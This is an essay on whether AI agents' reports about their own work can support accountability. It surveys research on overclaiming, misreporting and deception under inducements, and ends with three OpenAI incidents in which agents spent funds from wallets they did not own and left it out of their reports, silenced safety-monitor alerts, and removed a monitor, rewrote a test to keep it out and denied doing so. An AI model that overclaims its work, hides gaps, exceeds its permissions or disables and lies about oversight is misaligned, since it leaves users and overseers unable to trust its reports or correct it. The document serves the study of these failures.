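# Self-disclosure by AI agents as a basis for accountability

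## What accountability requires of an agent's own report

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that plans and acts over many steps, using tools to read files, run commands, send email or interact with websites. Its operator is whoever sets it up and runs it, and its developer is the company that trained the model. Agents do much of their work unwatched and then tell people, or other agents, who they are and what they did. A self-report is any statement an agent makes about its own identity, actions or misconduct.

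Self-reports matter more as people delegate longer pieces of work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues describe how software developers now hand a task to an agent and come back to a report instead of following each step. An agent that resumes the job in a later session also relies on the notes from the earlier one. The report is then often the main account anyone has of the work. Yet in the study's sample of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. It is therefore an open question how far people can rely on such reports when something goes wrong and someone has to answer for it.

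### From instruction to final report

Suppose an operator tells an agent to delete `customers.csv`, a list of customer addresses, and all its copies from the company's systems. The model can only write text, so a surrounding program, the agent harness, turns that text into actions. The model writes a line of reasoning and a command to list a folder, and the harness runs the command and returns the listing. The model then writes a delete command, and the harness runs it and returns a reply without errors. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) represents each step of such a run as a triple of reasoning, action and observation. The last step has no observation and ends instead with the final report to the user, which in this example is "deleted".

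An agent's transcript is a step-by-step record of its messages, its tool calls and the results. The results are stronger evidence than the reasoning because they come from the tools. The model wrote the reasoning, so it is also a self-report, and an unreliable one. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in models' prompts. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

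A transcript also differs from the actual state of the world, which *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, calls the outcome. In its example, a booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. If a copy of `customers.csv` remains in a backup folder, the operator reads "deleted" whether the agent saw the copy, never looked for it, or had no means of finding it.

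### What agents report, and to whom

An agent can report who it is and whom it acts for ("I am the records agent of this firm, working for its IT department"), what it did, and what it did wrong, such as also emptying the neighbouring folder when nobody had asked it to. Checking each of these claims requires different evidence.

A transcript does little to establish an agent's identity, because the agent usually knows its operator's name only from its instructions, which anyone can write. A stranger needs an attestation, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a verifiable claim, such as one about an agent's model version or permissions, that the other side can use without taking the issuer's word for it. The transcript and the outcome together are normally enough to establish what the agent did. Misconduct is harder to find because a reviewer has to look for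 things the instructions never mentioned, though an admission by the agent can make that search unnecessary.

Who receives an agent's report matters as much as what it contains. An operator can usually open the agent's transcript, but the owner of a website it visits cannot, and neither can another operator's agent that deals with it. Even within one system, an agent that hands part of its task to a subagent typically gets back only a summary. Regulators usually hear from the developer rather than the agent, so whatever the agent reported reaches them through a company with its own interests.

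Operators, auditors and regulators want different things from an agent's report. In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on agent security, Dykstra (2026) argues that an operator needs to know what the system is doing now, whether it is still within its authority and how to roll it back. An auditor or regulator needs to know which claims are being made, what evidence supports them and who accepted the remaining uncertainty. A report of "Deleted" gives an operator some of the information they need, but gives a regulator almost none.

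### Accountability as a relation

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. A narrower definition by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), suits the purpose better. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

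Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because without them an actor is only giving out information. The consequences can be informal and need not come from the forum itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste, and parliament may then put pressure on the minister. Transparency also falls short of accountability. If the company in the example put all its transcripts on a public website, nobody in particular would have to read them, and the company would not have to answer questions about them.

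An agent can supply an account and answer follow-up questions at any length, but it has very little to lose. The remedies that Cranefield and Oren collect from the literature include putting the failure right, compensating the people harmed, sanctioning those responsible and guaranteeing that it will not happen again. An operator can switch an agent off, and a developer can retrain the model, which may help prevent a repeat. Neither step compensates the customers whose addresses leaked. Dykstra notes that a human colleague who signs off on a change can testify and face sanctions, while an agent's approval makes no one responsible unless people have designed the surrounding system to assign responsibility. Agents may one day give and demand accounts themselves, but for now the actor in Bovens's sense is the operator or the developer, and the agent's report is evidence about conduct for which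 they answer.

To serve as that evidence a report has to be true, complete, checkable and tied to someone who can bear consequences.

An agent's claim can be true and still go beyond its evidence. An agent that lists one folder and reports that no copies remain might be right by luck. Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go further than the records. In one of their cases, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real software and saw the test pass in 19 milliseconds. It told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next try.

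An agent's report must be complete as well as true. "I ran the delete command on `customers.csv`" is true but does not mention the copy, and a forum cannot ask about something it has no reason to suspect. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims encourages omission, since an agent can avoid errors by reporting less.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines what makes a claim checkable. Before anyone reaches a verdict, the claim has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The word "deleted" specifies none of these. For the customer list, a checkable claim could specify the firm's current deletion policy, the systems it covers, a given week in March and the storage system's own inventory. The records may then support the claim, contradict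 it or leave it undecidable.

Zhao insists on naming the writer of each record, and a hypothetical case shows why. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for it. If that server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false. A reviewer with only the agent's log would have seen a confirmation and might have stopped there. Digital signatures would not solve this problem, because they protect log entries against later changes but cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to high-risk systems in stages from December 2027, requires that such systems can log events automatically but does not specify which records settle a given claim.

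Finally, the report has to lead to the person or organisation that runs the agent. If nobody can find out who that is, the forum has no one to question, even if the agent has confessed fully and accurately and its records match.

### When a report is unfaithful

Xu and colleagues give a formal definition for the commonest worry, the report that claims a success the agent did not have. Let x be the instruction, τ the transcript and R the final report. The function φ_exec(x, τ) equals 1 if the transcript supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and 0 if it does not. The function φ_report(x, R) equals 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion, and 0 otherwise. The report is unfaithful when

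φ_exec(x, τ) < φ_report(x, R)

Since both functions take only the values 0 and 1, this condition is met only when the agent reports completion but the transcript does not support it. An agent that fails and reports the failure is faithful, and so is an agent that could not open the right file, used another source and disclosed the switch. If an agent finishes the job without claiming to have done so, the inequality is reversed, and Xu and colleagues leave that case aside.

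The definition does not refer to intent. Guo, Liu and colleagues had already published essentially the same inequality in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), calling it "agentic upward deception" by analogy with employees who hide failures from their superiors. Xu and colleagues kept the comparison but dropped the word "deception", arguing that nobody can infer intent from a transcript alone. This seems the better choice for accountability. The operator who wrongly believes the list is gone faces the same risk whatever led the agent to write "deleted", and two reviewers can agree on the mismatch even if they disagree about whether models have intentions. Intent may matter later, when a forum decides on consequences or a developer tries to work out what to fix.

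The customer list example shows how the definition applies to different faults. If the folder listing showed the backup copy, the agent left it alone, and the report reads "deleted, including all copies", the report is false and the transcript contradicts it. If the report instead reads "I deleted `customers.csv`", every word is true, but the agent has omitted the copy it saw. That report is also unfaithful under the definition, because it strongly implies that the job is finished. If the copy was on a server that none of the agent's tools could reach, and nothing in the transcript hinted at it, the same report is faithful because the transcript supports completion, even though the list still exists. Only a check of the outcome will find this honest error.

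The definition is coarse because it allows only one yes or no for a whole task, whereas an agent can finish its work and still misdescribe it. One agent in the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied added four files to a list of six pending items and reported a total of 14. A report can also combine false statements with omissions. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, one model reported that two test tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The model also left out four regressions that it had recorded for the version it delivered.

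### How much an agent's word is worth

One view is that agents' self-reports are informative because agents know most about their own conduct. An agent can also summarise a long run with little effort, while a person would have to read the whole transcript. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defends self-reported reasoning along these lines. It grants that an agent may construct a tidy story after the fact, but argues that such reports are much more useful than no structured account. It compares them to doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions, which are also self-reported and which audits still depend on. Reviewers can also test agents' reports in bulk, for example by counting how often agents that report ruling out a network fault actually ran the relevant checks.

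Agents' admissions of partial completion or failure seem especially informative. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, and an admission may omit other faults even if no record contradicts it. But if training rewards favour claims of success, as some researchers suspect, an admission made despite that pressure deserves more credit.

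The opposing view is that a report written by the party under scrutiny proves little. Dykstra calls it "a polished form of self-attestation" when one agent writes a software fix, writes the tests, summarises the results and certifies that they suffice. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) dismisses an audit built on self-reported logs as "a narrative, not evidence", and adds that a second agent running on the same model does not help, because its agreement only repeats the same opinion. The comparison with doctors also looks weaker on this view, since people trust case notes partly because a doctor who falsifies them can lose a licence.

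Agents may not be the best source on their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Predictions based on a description of the situation barely correlated with measured behaviour (+0.04). When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to +0.24, but their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" correlated with the measured behaviour about as well (+0.28). The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

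These were forecasts, and finished work is easier to report accurately, so the result does not refute the first view. But when Blandfort and Pawar supplied a record of a model's past behaviour, an outside model made better predictions from it (+0.28) than the model itself did (+0.19). If accounts of past work follow the same pattern, an agent's advantage comes from having the record, and anyone else with the record could do as well. A self-report would then be most useful to a reader who cannot get the transcript or has no time to read it, but that reader is also the least able to catch a false report.

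## A test of whether agents read the files they said they had read

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how far a reader without the transcript can trust an agent's claims about which files it has read. They gave agents folders of files to review, then compared what each agent told its user with the files it had opened. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, came out in September 2026 with results from twelve models and 1,140 runs.

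An overclaim, in their sense, is a report of work that the agent's transcript shows it did not do. This is easier to establish than the mismatch over task completion described earlier, because it requires checking only whether the agent opened the file, not judging the quality of its review.

### Five folders and fifteen planted defects

In each of the five tasks, the agent writes a one-page brief. Three tasks concern code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a company's cloud configuration (100 files), and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). In another, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs, and in the last, it plans a software team's next few weeks of work from a backlog of 519 documents.

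The researchers did not break any tools or put pressure on the agents. They also asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review, so an agent that had skipped files had an obvious place to mention it. Every folder fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models. The largest folder fills 76% of the smallest of these windows, and the other folders fill 27% or less.

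Those eight models ran in their own companies' command-line tools, as they would for a paying customer. Four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's tool, Claude Code. Each model attempted every task 20 times, except Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks and so contributed only 40 runs.

The folders contain 15 planted defects, such as a billing service that stores full card numbers and a nightly backup that reports success while failing. Before the main test, Smyth and colleagues checked that a model shown only the relevant files would find each defect. They also checked that it reported nothing when they repaired the defect or withheld any file needed to see it.

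### What counts as opening a file

A program calculates coverage from the transcript. For each file, it lists the lines that appear in no other file in the folder, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing. If at least one of those lines appears in a tool result, the file counts as touched. The line has to be unique because a closing bracket or a standard heading could have come from dozens of files. A file name in a folder listing does not count because it doesn't show the model any of the file's contents. If a subagent reads the line, it counts towards the main agent's coverage.

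Smyth and colleagues deliberately set a very low threshold of one line per file, because they did not want to penalize an agent when it sensibly searches a folder for password handling instead of reading all of it. As a result, a search that returns a single line from each of 221 files earns full coverage. If the agent then says that it read all 221 files in full, the benchmark records a complete run and no overclaim.

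In one proof review, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol told the user it had read all 240 proofs. It had seen 57% of the lines, but the run counts as complete because the agent touched all 240 files. Agents had read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs where they touched every file, and they read every line in only 19.3% of all runs. The measure therefore makes the agents look more honest than a stricter one would.

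Classifying the agents' claims takes judgement, so the researchers used another model, Claude Opus 4.8. It received each agent's final message and saved report, plus the computed list of touched and untouched files. It classified each incomplete run as an overclaim if the agent claimed to have read everything, an admission if it disclosed the gap, or an omission if it did neither. When the researchers repeated each verdict eight times, all eight agreed in 705 of 774 runs. Most splits were between overclaim and omission, so they hardly affect the count of admissions.

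Comparing a statement with a list of files is easy, though a judge can still make the same mistake eight times. Models do much worse without the list. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) asked five model judges to spot false claims of success in the records of existing agent benchmarks. No judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one of the benchmarks, the judges relied on confident closing language, which is what an overclaiming agent produces.

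### Most incomplete reviews hid the gap

Agents left at least one file entirely unread in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). They claimed a complete review in 409 of those incomplete runs (52.8%), did not mention the gap in 213 (27.5%) and admitted it in 152 (19.6%). Smyth and colleagues classify the first two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, as misleading.

In the worst case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and told its user that it had read all 240 in full. It found none of the three planted errors. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 payments files and wrote that it had read every module, "not a sample". The only defect it missed was in one of the 46 files it skipped.

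Omissions can mislead more subtly, whether or not the agent intends them to. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file does not show the model its contents, and the agent had never opened 85 of them.

In some other runs, the same models clearly reported what they had not read. In another proof review, Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, broke that figure down by folder, and described the 113 unread proofs in one folder as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

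Every model misled its user in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. When Opus 5 left a review incomplete, it either admitted the gap or claimed the review was complete. Grok-4.6, from xAI, made only eight explicit false claims in 100 runs but said nothing about the gap in 54. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews than the weaker ones.

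### What an unqualified report is worth

Suppose an operator receives one of these reviews and it mentions no gap. How likely is it that the agent opened every file? The benchmark gives no direct answer, because nobody classified the wording of the complete runs. If none of the 366 complete runs disclosed a gap, then 366 + 213 + 409 = 988 runs ended in an unqualified report, and the agent had touched every file in

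366 / 988 ≈ 37%

of them. An operator who knew only that 32% of all runs were complete would have learned very little from the report. Complete runs always produce an unqualified report, on this assumption, but incomplete runs produce one 80% of the time as well. Seeing one multiplies the odds of a complete review by only 1/0.80, or about 1.24.

An admission is far more informative. On the same assumption, all 152 admissions came from runs with unread files, so an admission lowers the chance that the review was complete from 32% to zero. It can also show the operator where to look next, as the Opus 5 report did.

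The assumption probably favors the agents slightly. An agent that touched every file through searches might well have said that it read only some of them in full. If 50 of the 366 complete runs included such a disclosure, 316 of 938 unqualified reports (34%) would be right, and 152 of 202 admissions (75%) would come from runs with an untouched file. The 37% is thus a ceiling for these runs, and the gap between claims and admissions remains even if the assumption is wrong by a fairly large amount.

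Even an explicit claim to have read everything was more likely false than true. Only 366 runs were complete, so at most 366 of the 775 claims (47%) were correct. The claims were less reliable still if "complete" means reading every line, since only about 220 of all 988 runs (22%) did that.

The share varies a good deal by model. The last column below repeats the 37% calculation for each.

| Model | Runs | All files touched | Admitted gap | Silent | Claimed complete review | Unqualified reports that were right |
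|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 51% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 29% |
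| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 23% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 23% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 0% |
| All models | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 37% |

Admissions are informative partly because agents that finished the job rarely make them. If agents learned to attach the same disclaimer to every report, an operator could infer as little from an admission as from a claim of success now.

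### What the false claims concealed

Overclaiming runs missed 720 of 1,237 planted defects (58.2%), counting each defect once for every run that could have found it. Complete runs missed 342 of 1,055 (32.4%), and silent runs missed 42.0%. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was partial.

The comparison between these groups is rough because they contain different mixes of tasks. For instance, admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. Whether the agent saw the evidence matters most. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. A false claim to have read a file gives the user a reason to stop looking for the defect, although it does not cause the agent to miss it.

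Opening a file does not guarantee that an agent has checked its contents either. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form, apparently without noticing that the file was different, then certified the proof and stated that it had checked the argument line by line. A transcript can show that the model received the text, but not that it checked the proof.

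### Sharing the reading among subagents

If agents skip files because the reading is tedious, dividing it among subagents might help. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the rest. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%.

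Agents were less candid about the remaining gaps when they used subagents. Among incomplete runs, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The two sets of incomplete runs are not quite comparable, since subagents had already removed the easier cases. Opus 5, for example, had 28 incomplete runs without subagents and six with them. Still, admissions fell from 66 to 12, a much steeper drop than the fall in incomplete runs from 342 to 195. One possible reason is that main agents rely on their subagents' summaries. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

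Subagents did make unqualified reports more reliable for the reader, though. By the same calculation as before, an unqualified report was right in 258 of 534 cases (48%) without subagents and in 405 of 588 (69%) with them. This was because agents with subagents left fewer gaps, although they were no more honest about the gaps that remained.

The wording of the request may also have affected how many files the agents touched. Opus 5 and the three GPT models touched every file in 47% of the runs where subagents were forbidden, against 30% in the main test. These models never used subagents in the main test, so the ban itself should not have made a difference. The instruction that forbade subagents also told the agent to carry out all of the work itself, which may explain the increase. The experiment was not designed to test this, so the result is only suggestive.

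### How far the figures carry over

The test has only five tasks, which the researchers chose to be demanding. They say that simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour, so they built larger ones with nested directories and defects spread over several files. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. To keep the folders out of training data, they share them only with vetted researchers, which makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce.

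The choice of hard tasks affects the 37% figure most, because that figure depends on how often agents finish. If agents did 1,000 easier reviews, opened every file in 900 of them, and hid the gaps in 80 of the other 100, they would produce 980 unqualified reports, of which 900 (92%) would be right. The rate at which agents hide gaps is more worrying because it need not improve when tasks get easier, though whether it would stay near 80% is unknown.

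Guo and colleagues tested agents on 200 impossible tasks. They disabled the file-reading tool, supplied a file that lacked the answer, or asked for a download that could not succeed. Averaged over eleven models, the agents failed to mention the disabled tool in 62.5% of cases. When the requested document did not exist online, they wrote a fake one and passed it off as the download in 45.0% of cases.

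Simple changes to the instructions reduced concealed failures but did not eliminate them. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an instruction not to guess and to report problems cut the rate of concealed failures from 63.8% to 25.0%. Dropping the demand for a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice, cut it from 87.5% to 47.5%. A format with no option for "could not open the file" seems to encourage a made-up answer. Because no agent could succeed in these tests, they don't show how reliable a claim of success is when success is possible. OverclaimBench tests such claims on tasks that agents can complete.

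Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, tested what makes false reports more likely by writing 1,532 tasks in two versions each, one neutral and one with an added inducement: a threat, a reward, a lack of checks or a conflicting demand. Across nine models, the inducements raised the average rate of deception from about 10% to 51% in tasks that involve reporting tool results, and from 31% to 87% in long tasks with changing facts. Grok 4.5's rate on the long tasks rose from 3% to almost 100%, so a low rate under neutral conditions is a poor guide to how a model will behave under pressure.

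In the tool tasks, rewards raised deception more than any other inducement for eight of the nine models. Combining inducements reduced deception. Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of runs with a reward alone, but with all four inducements it deceived in only 19.3% and refused outright in 57.0%. The combination probably looked like a request to cheat. A bonus for a complete application looks like an ordinary workplace incentive, and operators create such incentives all the time without meaning to.

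Rates were lowest in software work, and Xu, Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because tests can expose a false claim. Advani found a similar contrast. In two kinds of simulated customer service, 45–48% of failed runs ended in a false claim of success, compared with 3% in a telecom setting where the customer also operates some of the controls. Perhaps agents make fewer false claims there because the customer can see whether the phone works.

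The best evidence from ordinary use, rather than tests, comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026). *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* analysed 20,574 real coding sessions that developers had made public. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and 22.58% of those episodes (about 3,640) involved inaccurate self-reporting. These 3,640 episodes occurred in at most 18% of sessions, since some sessions may have had more than one.

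The true rate of misreporting could be higher, because the study counts only failures that developers noticed and complained about. Developers have little reason to complain when an agent tells them it read every file. In episodes with a logged resolution, the agent corrected itself unprompted only 3% of the time.

Tang and colleagues also found that self-reporting makes up a growing share of episodes even as the overall rate of trouble falls. But the growth is not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line sessions alone. Part of it may come from the shift towards command-line agents, which have a higher share of such episodes.

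### Why agents overclaim

Models older than those in OverclaimBench also behaved this way. In April 2025, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury and colleagues at the AI research lab Transluce, documented OpenAI's o3 claiming actions it had never taken. OpenAI later blamed the graders used in training, which had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

That explanation rests on how reinforcement learning works. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader cannot check whether the agent opened the files, then claiming "I reviewed everything" scores as well as a real review and takes much less effort. An honest "I read 74 of the 240" may even score lower, in which case training would make such admissions less likely.

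Smyth and colleagues offer a second possibility, in which the graders never make a mistake. Suppose the training tasks were short enough that models always did the work they reported. A model that had learned to do the work would then earn the same scores as one that had learned to report the work. The two would behave differently only later, when someone gave them 240 proofs. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

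The two accounts differ on whether graders ever rewarded a false report. For o3, OpenAI's explanation supports the first account. For the other models, the evidence would be in training records that only the developers hold. OverclaimBench does not test either account.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence that training can push models this way. The researchers took versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, while the other's swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

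The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, showed the same pattern. The late version's rate before it had read any of the documents was also close to 87%, so by default it behaved much as if the grader rewarded finishing.

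This result fits the first account well, but it does not prove that reward-seeking causes overclaims in released models, which do get safety training. Breaking a promise is also more deliberate than forgetting to mention some unread files. Still, the result means an agent may report honestly in a test because it expects a grader to reward honesty.

Guo and colleagues suggest a more mundane cause. A tool failure reaches the agent as one line of text with no consequences attached, so the agent may treat it as a temporary error and carry on. This could explain some of their results, but it cannot explain much of what OverclaimBench found, because the researchers there left the tools intact.

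Evidence from smaller models suggests that agents misreport what they have read not only because they lose track of it. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three open models as the models worked on tasks like Guo's. The classifier detected unfaithful runs better than the best model judge did, and it could raise an alarm before the agent wrote its report. Prompting the agent to review its own record after an alarm cut unfaithful reports by 40.6% on average. The classifier may partly have been detecting tool failures, because every successful run in the data counted as faithful. Even so, these agents often had what they needed to write a better report.

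After o3, OpenAI tried to fix the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting that the tasks could not be done. GPT-5.6-sol, a later model, deceived in only 2.2% of cases in the neutral tool tasks of Xu, Yu and colleagues, some of which include explicit tool errors. In OverclaimBench, it misled its user in 56 of 100 runs, all of them among the 59 in which it had left files unread. The two tests use different definitions and judges, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference in the model's behavior. The model may have learned to admit that a tool is broken without learning to admit that it skipped the reading.

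## Coding agents at OpenAI that omitted or denied what they had done

An agent can also finish the whole job but not report something it did without permission along the way. OverclaimBench cannot detect this because it only compares what agents claim to have read with the files they opened. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed three such cases from its own training and engineering work. A month earlier, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, it had launched a voluntary scheme for publishing cases of misalignment, which means a model acting against the intentions of the people who build or use it.

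| Date (2026) | Instruction | What the agent did | What it reported | How the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Publish programs on a test network, with no funded account and no permission to use one it found | Paid the fees from someone else's account | The work was done | OpenAI found it on 25 September while reviewing past activity |
| 3 October | Build test tasks from staff feedback in Slack, and post nothing there | Silenced safety alerts | No messages had been sent | The monitor had kept recording, though press accounts leave open who noticed |
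| 6 October | Copy a software setup, keep the existing tools, never disable the monitor | Removed the monitor | The work was done; when asked, it denied removing the monitor | The user asked, and OpenAI found the answer false |

### A true statement that misled

The agent in the Slack case ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released. A researcher asked it to turn employees' comments in Slack, a workplace chat app, into tasks for evaluating models. The software the agent was working on included a misalignment monitor, which checks what models do and alerts the security team to suspicious behaviour.

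When the monitor stalled, the agent first concluded that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts. It then changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, the monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that no messages had been sent.

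That statement was true, and a reviewer who checked it against the Slack channel would have found nothing wrong. It was true partly because the agent had silenced the alerts, which would have arrived as Slack messages. The researcher had asked for no messages and heard that there were none, so he or she had no obvious reason to ask about the security team.

### The missing source of funds

The June case involved an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, which was still in training. Its task was to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and to publish smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger) on Sepolia, a network where developers test their work using tokens with no market value. Publishing there still requires a fee in those tokens. OpenAI had supplied no funded wallet and "gave no permission to spend funds from an account the ...",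 according to its report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*.

After failing to get free tokens, the model looked for accounts that anyone could open with publicly known recovery phrases, the strings of words that generate a wallet's secret keys. It checked 362 addresses and paid from one that held enough. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* reproduces some of the model's reasoning, which raises the question of whether using the funds was ethical and ends with "Fine" after concluding that they were "effectively abandoned" and worthless.

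In its final answer, the model reported that the deployment had succeeded. It also described the state of the app's trading button, according to CoinGape's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Reveals Its AI Agent Stole Funds*, but did not say whose account had paid. Unlike the statement about Slack messages, this answer did not mention the forbidden subject at all. Someone could find the omission only by reading the transcript and knowing what the model was allowed to do. OpenAI did this three months later, after it expanded its monitoring.

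Xu and colleagues' definition of an unfaithful report is ambiguous in this case because it depends on whether the agent completed the task "as required". If the contracts only had to work, the agent succeeded and its report of success was faithful. If the agent also had to stay within its permissions, the same report was unfaithful. A reviewer has to decide what the task required before applying the definition.

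An older definition covers omissions better. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines covert actions as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information", which can apply even when the task succeeds. It is unclear, though, whether this omission was deliberate. The model noticed the ethical question in its reasoning, but the published excerpts do not show it deciding to hide the answer. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* suggests that the model may have seen no need to explain something it had already justified to itself.

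If that is right, asking agents to list anything they did without permission would not have helped, since the agent had persuaded itself that its action was acceptable. Asking it to list every account it had used would have been more likely to work, because the answer wouldn't depend on the agent's judgement of what was allowed.

### A false answer to a direct question

In the 6 October case, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy a serving path, the code through which requests reach a model, from another programmer's work. The agent removed the monitor from the user's code. It also replaced an automatic test that guaranteed monitoring with one that would fail if someone put the monitor back.

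Astra then reported that the work was done and did not mention the monitor. Until then, its reporting had failed in the same way as the June model's. When the user asked about the monitor, Astra replied, "No I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them*.

The user's own code had included a test to make sure that monitoring was there. That counts against defending the answer by stressing the word "enabled", on the grounds that the code Astra was copying had no monitor configured. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that Astra "lied", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

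Accounts differ on what prompted the question. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* reports that researchers noticed the change and then asked about it, while Help Net Security mentions only the question. The denial would not have misled the researchers for long if they already knew about the change, but a user who asked only as a precaution could have believed it and not investigated further.

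The denial is the worst of the three failures by ordinary human standards, but it is also the easiest to prove, because anyone who can open the code can check it. The harder problem is that the user asked the agent directly, as Bovens expects a forum to do, and the answer left the user worse informed than the agent's silence had.

### How a prohibition became "as appropriate"

Entrelíneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Sol y GPT-6) desactivaron* reports that another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor, even temporarily. When Astra handed the migration to a subagent, it loosened the requirement to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. That code had no monitor configured, so both agents took the phrase to mean no monitoring. Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno disattivato il sistema di monitoraggio* adds that Astra then confirmed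 that the migration should go ahead without monitoring.

Someone who read only the subagent's record would see an agent doing roughly what its instructions allowed. They would find the breach only by comparing the instruction Astra received with the one it passed on. The human user may not have been able to do this from memory, because the explicit prohibition came from another agent.

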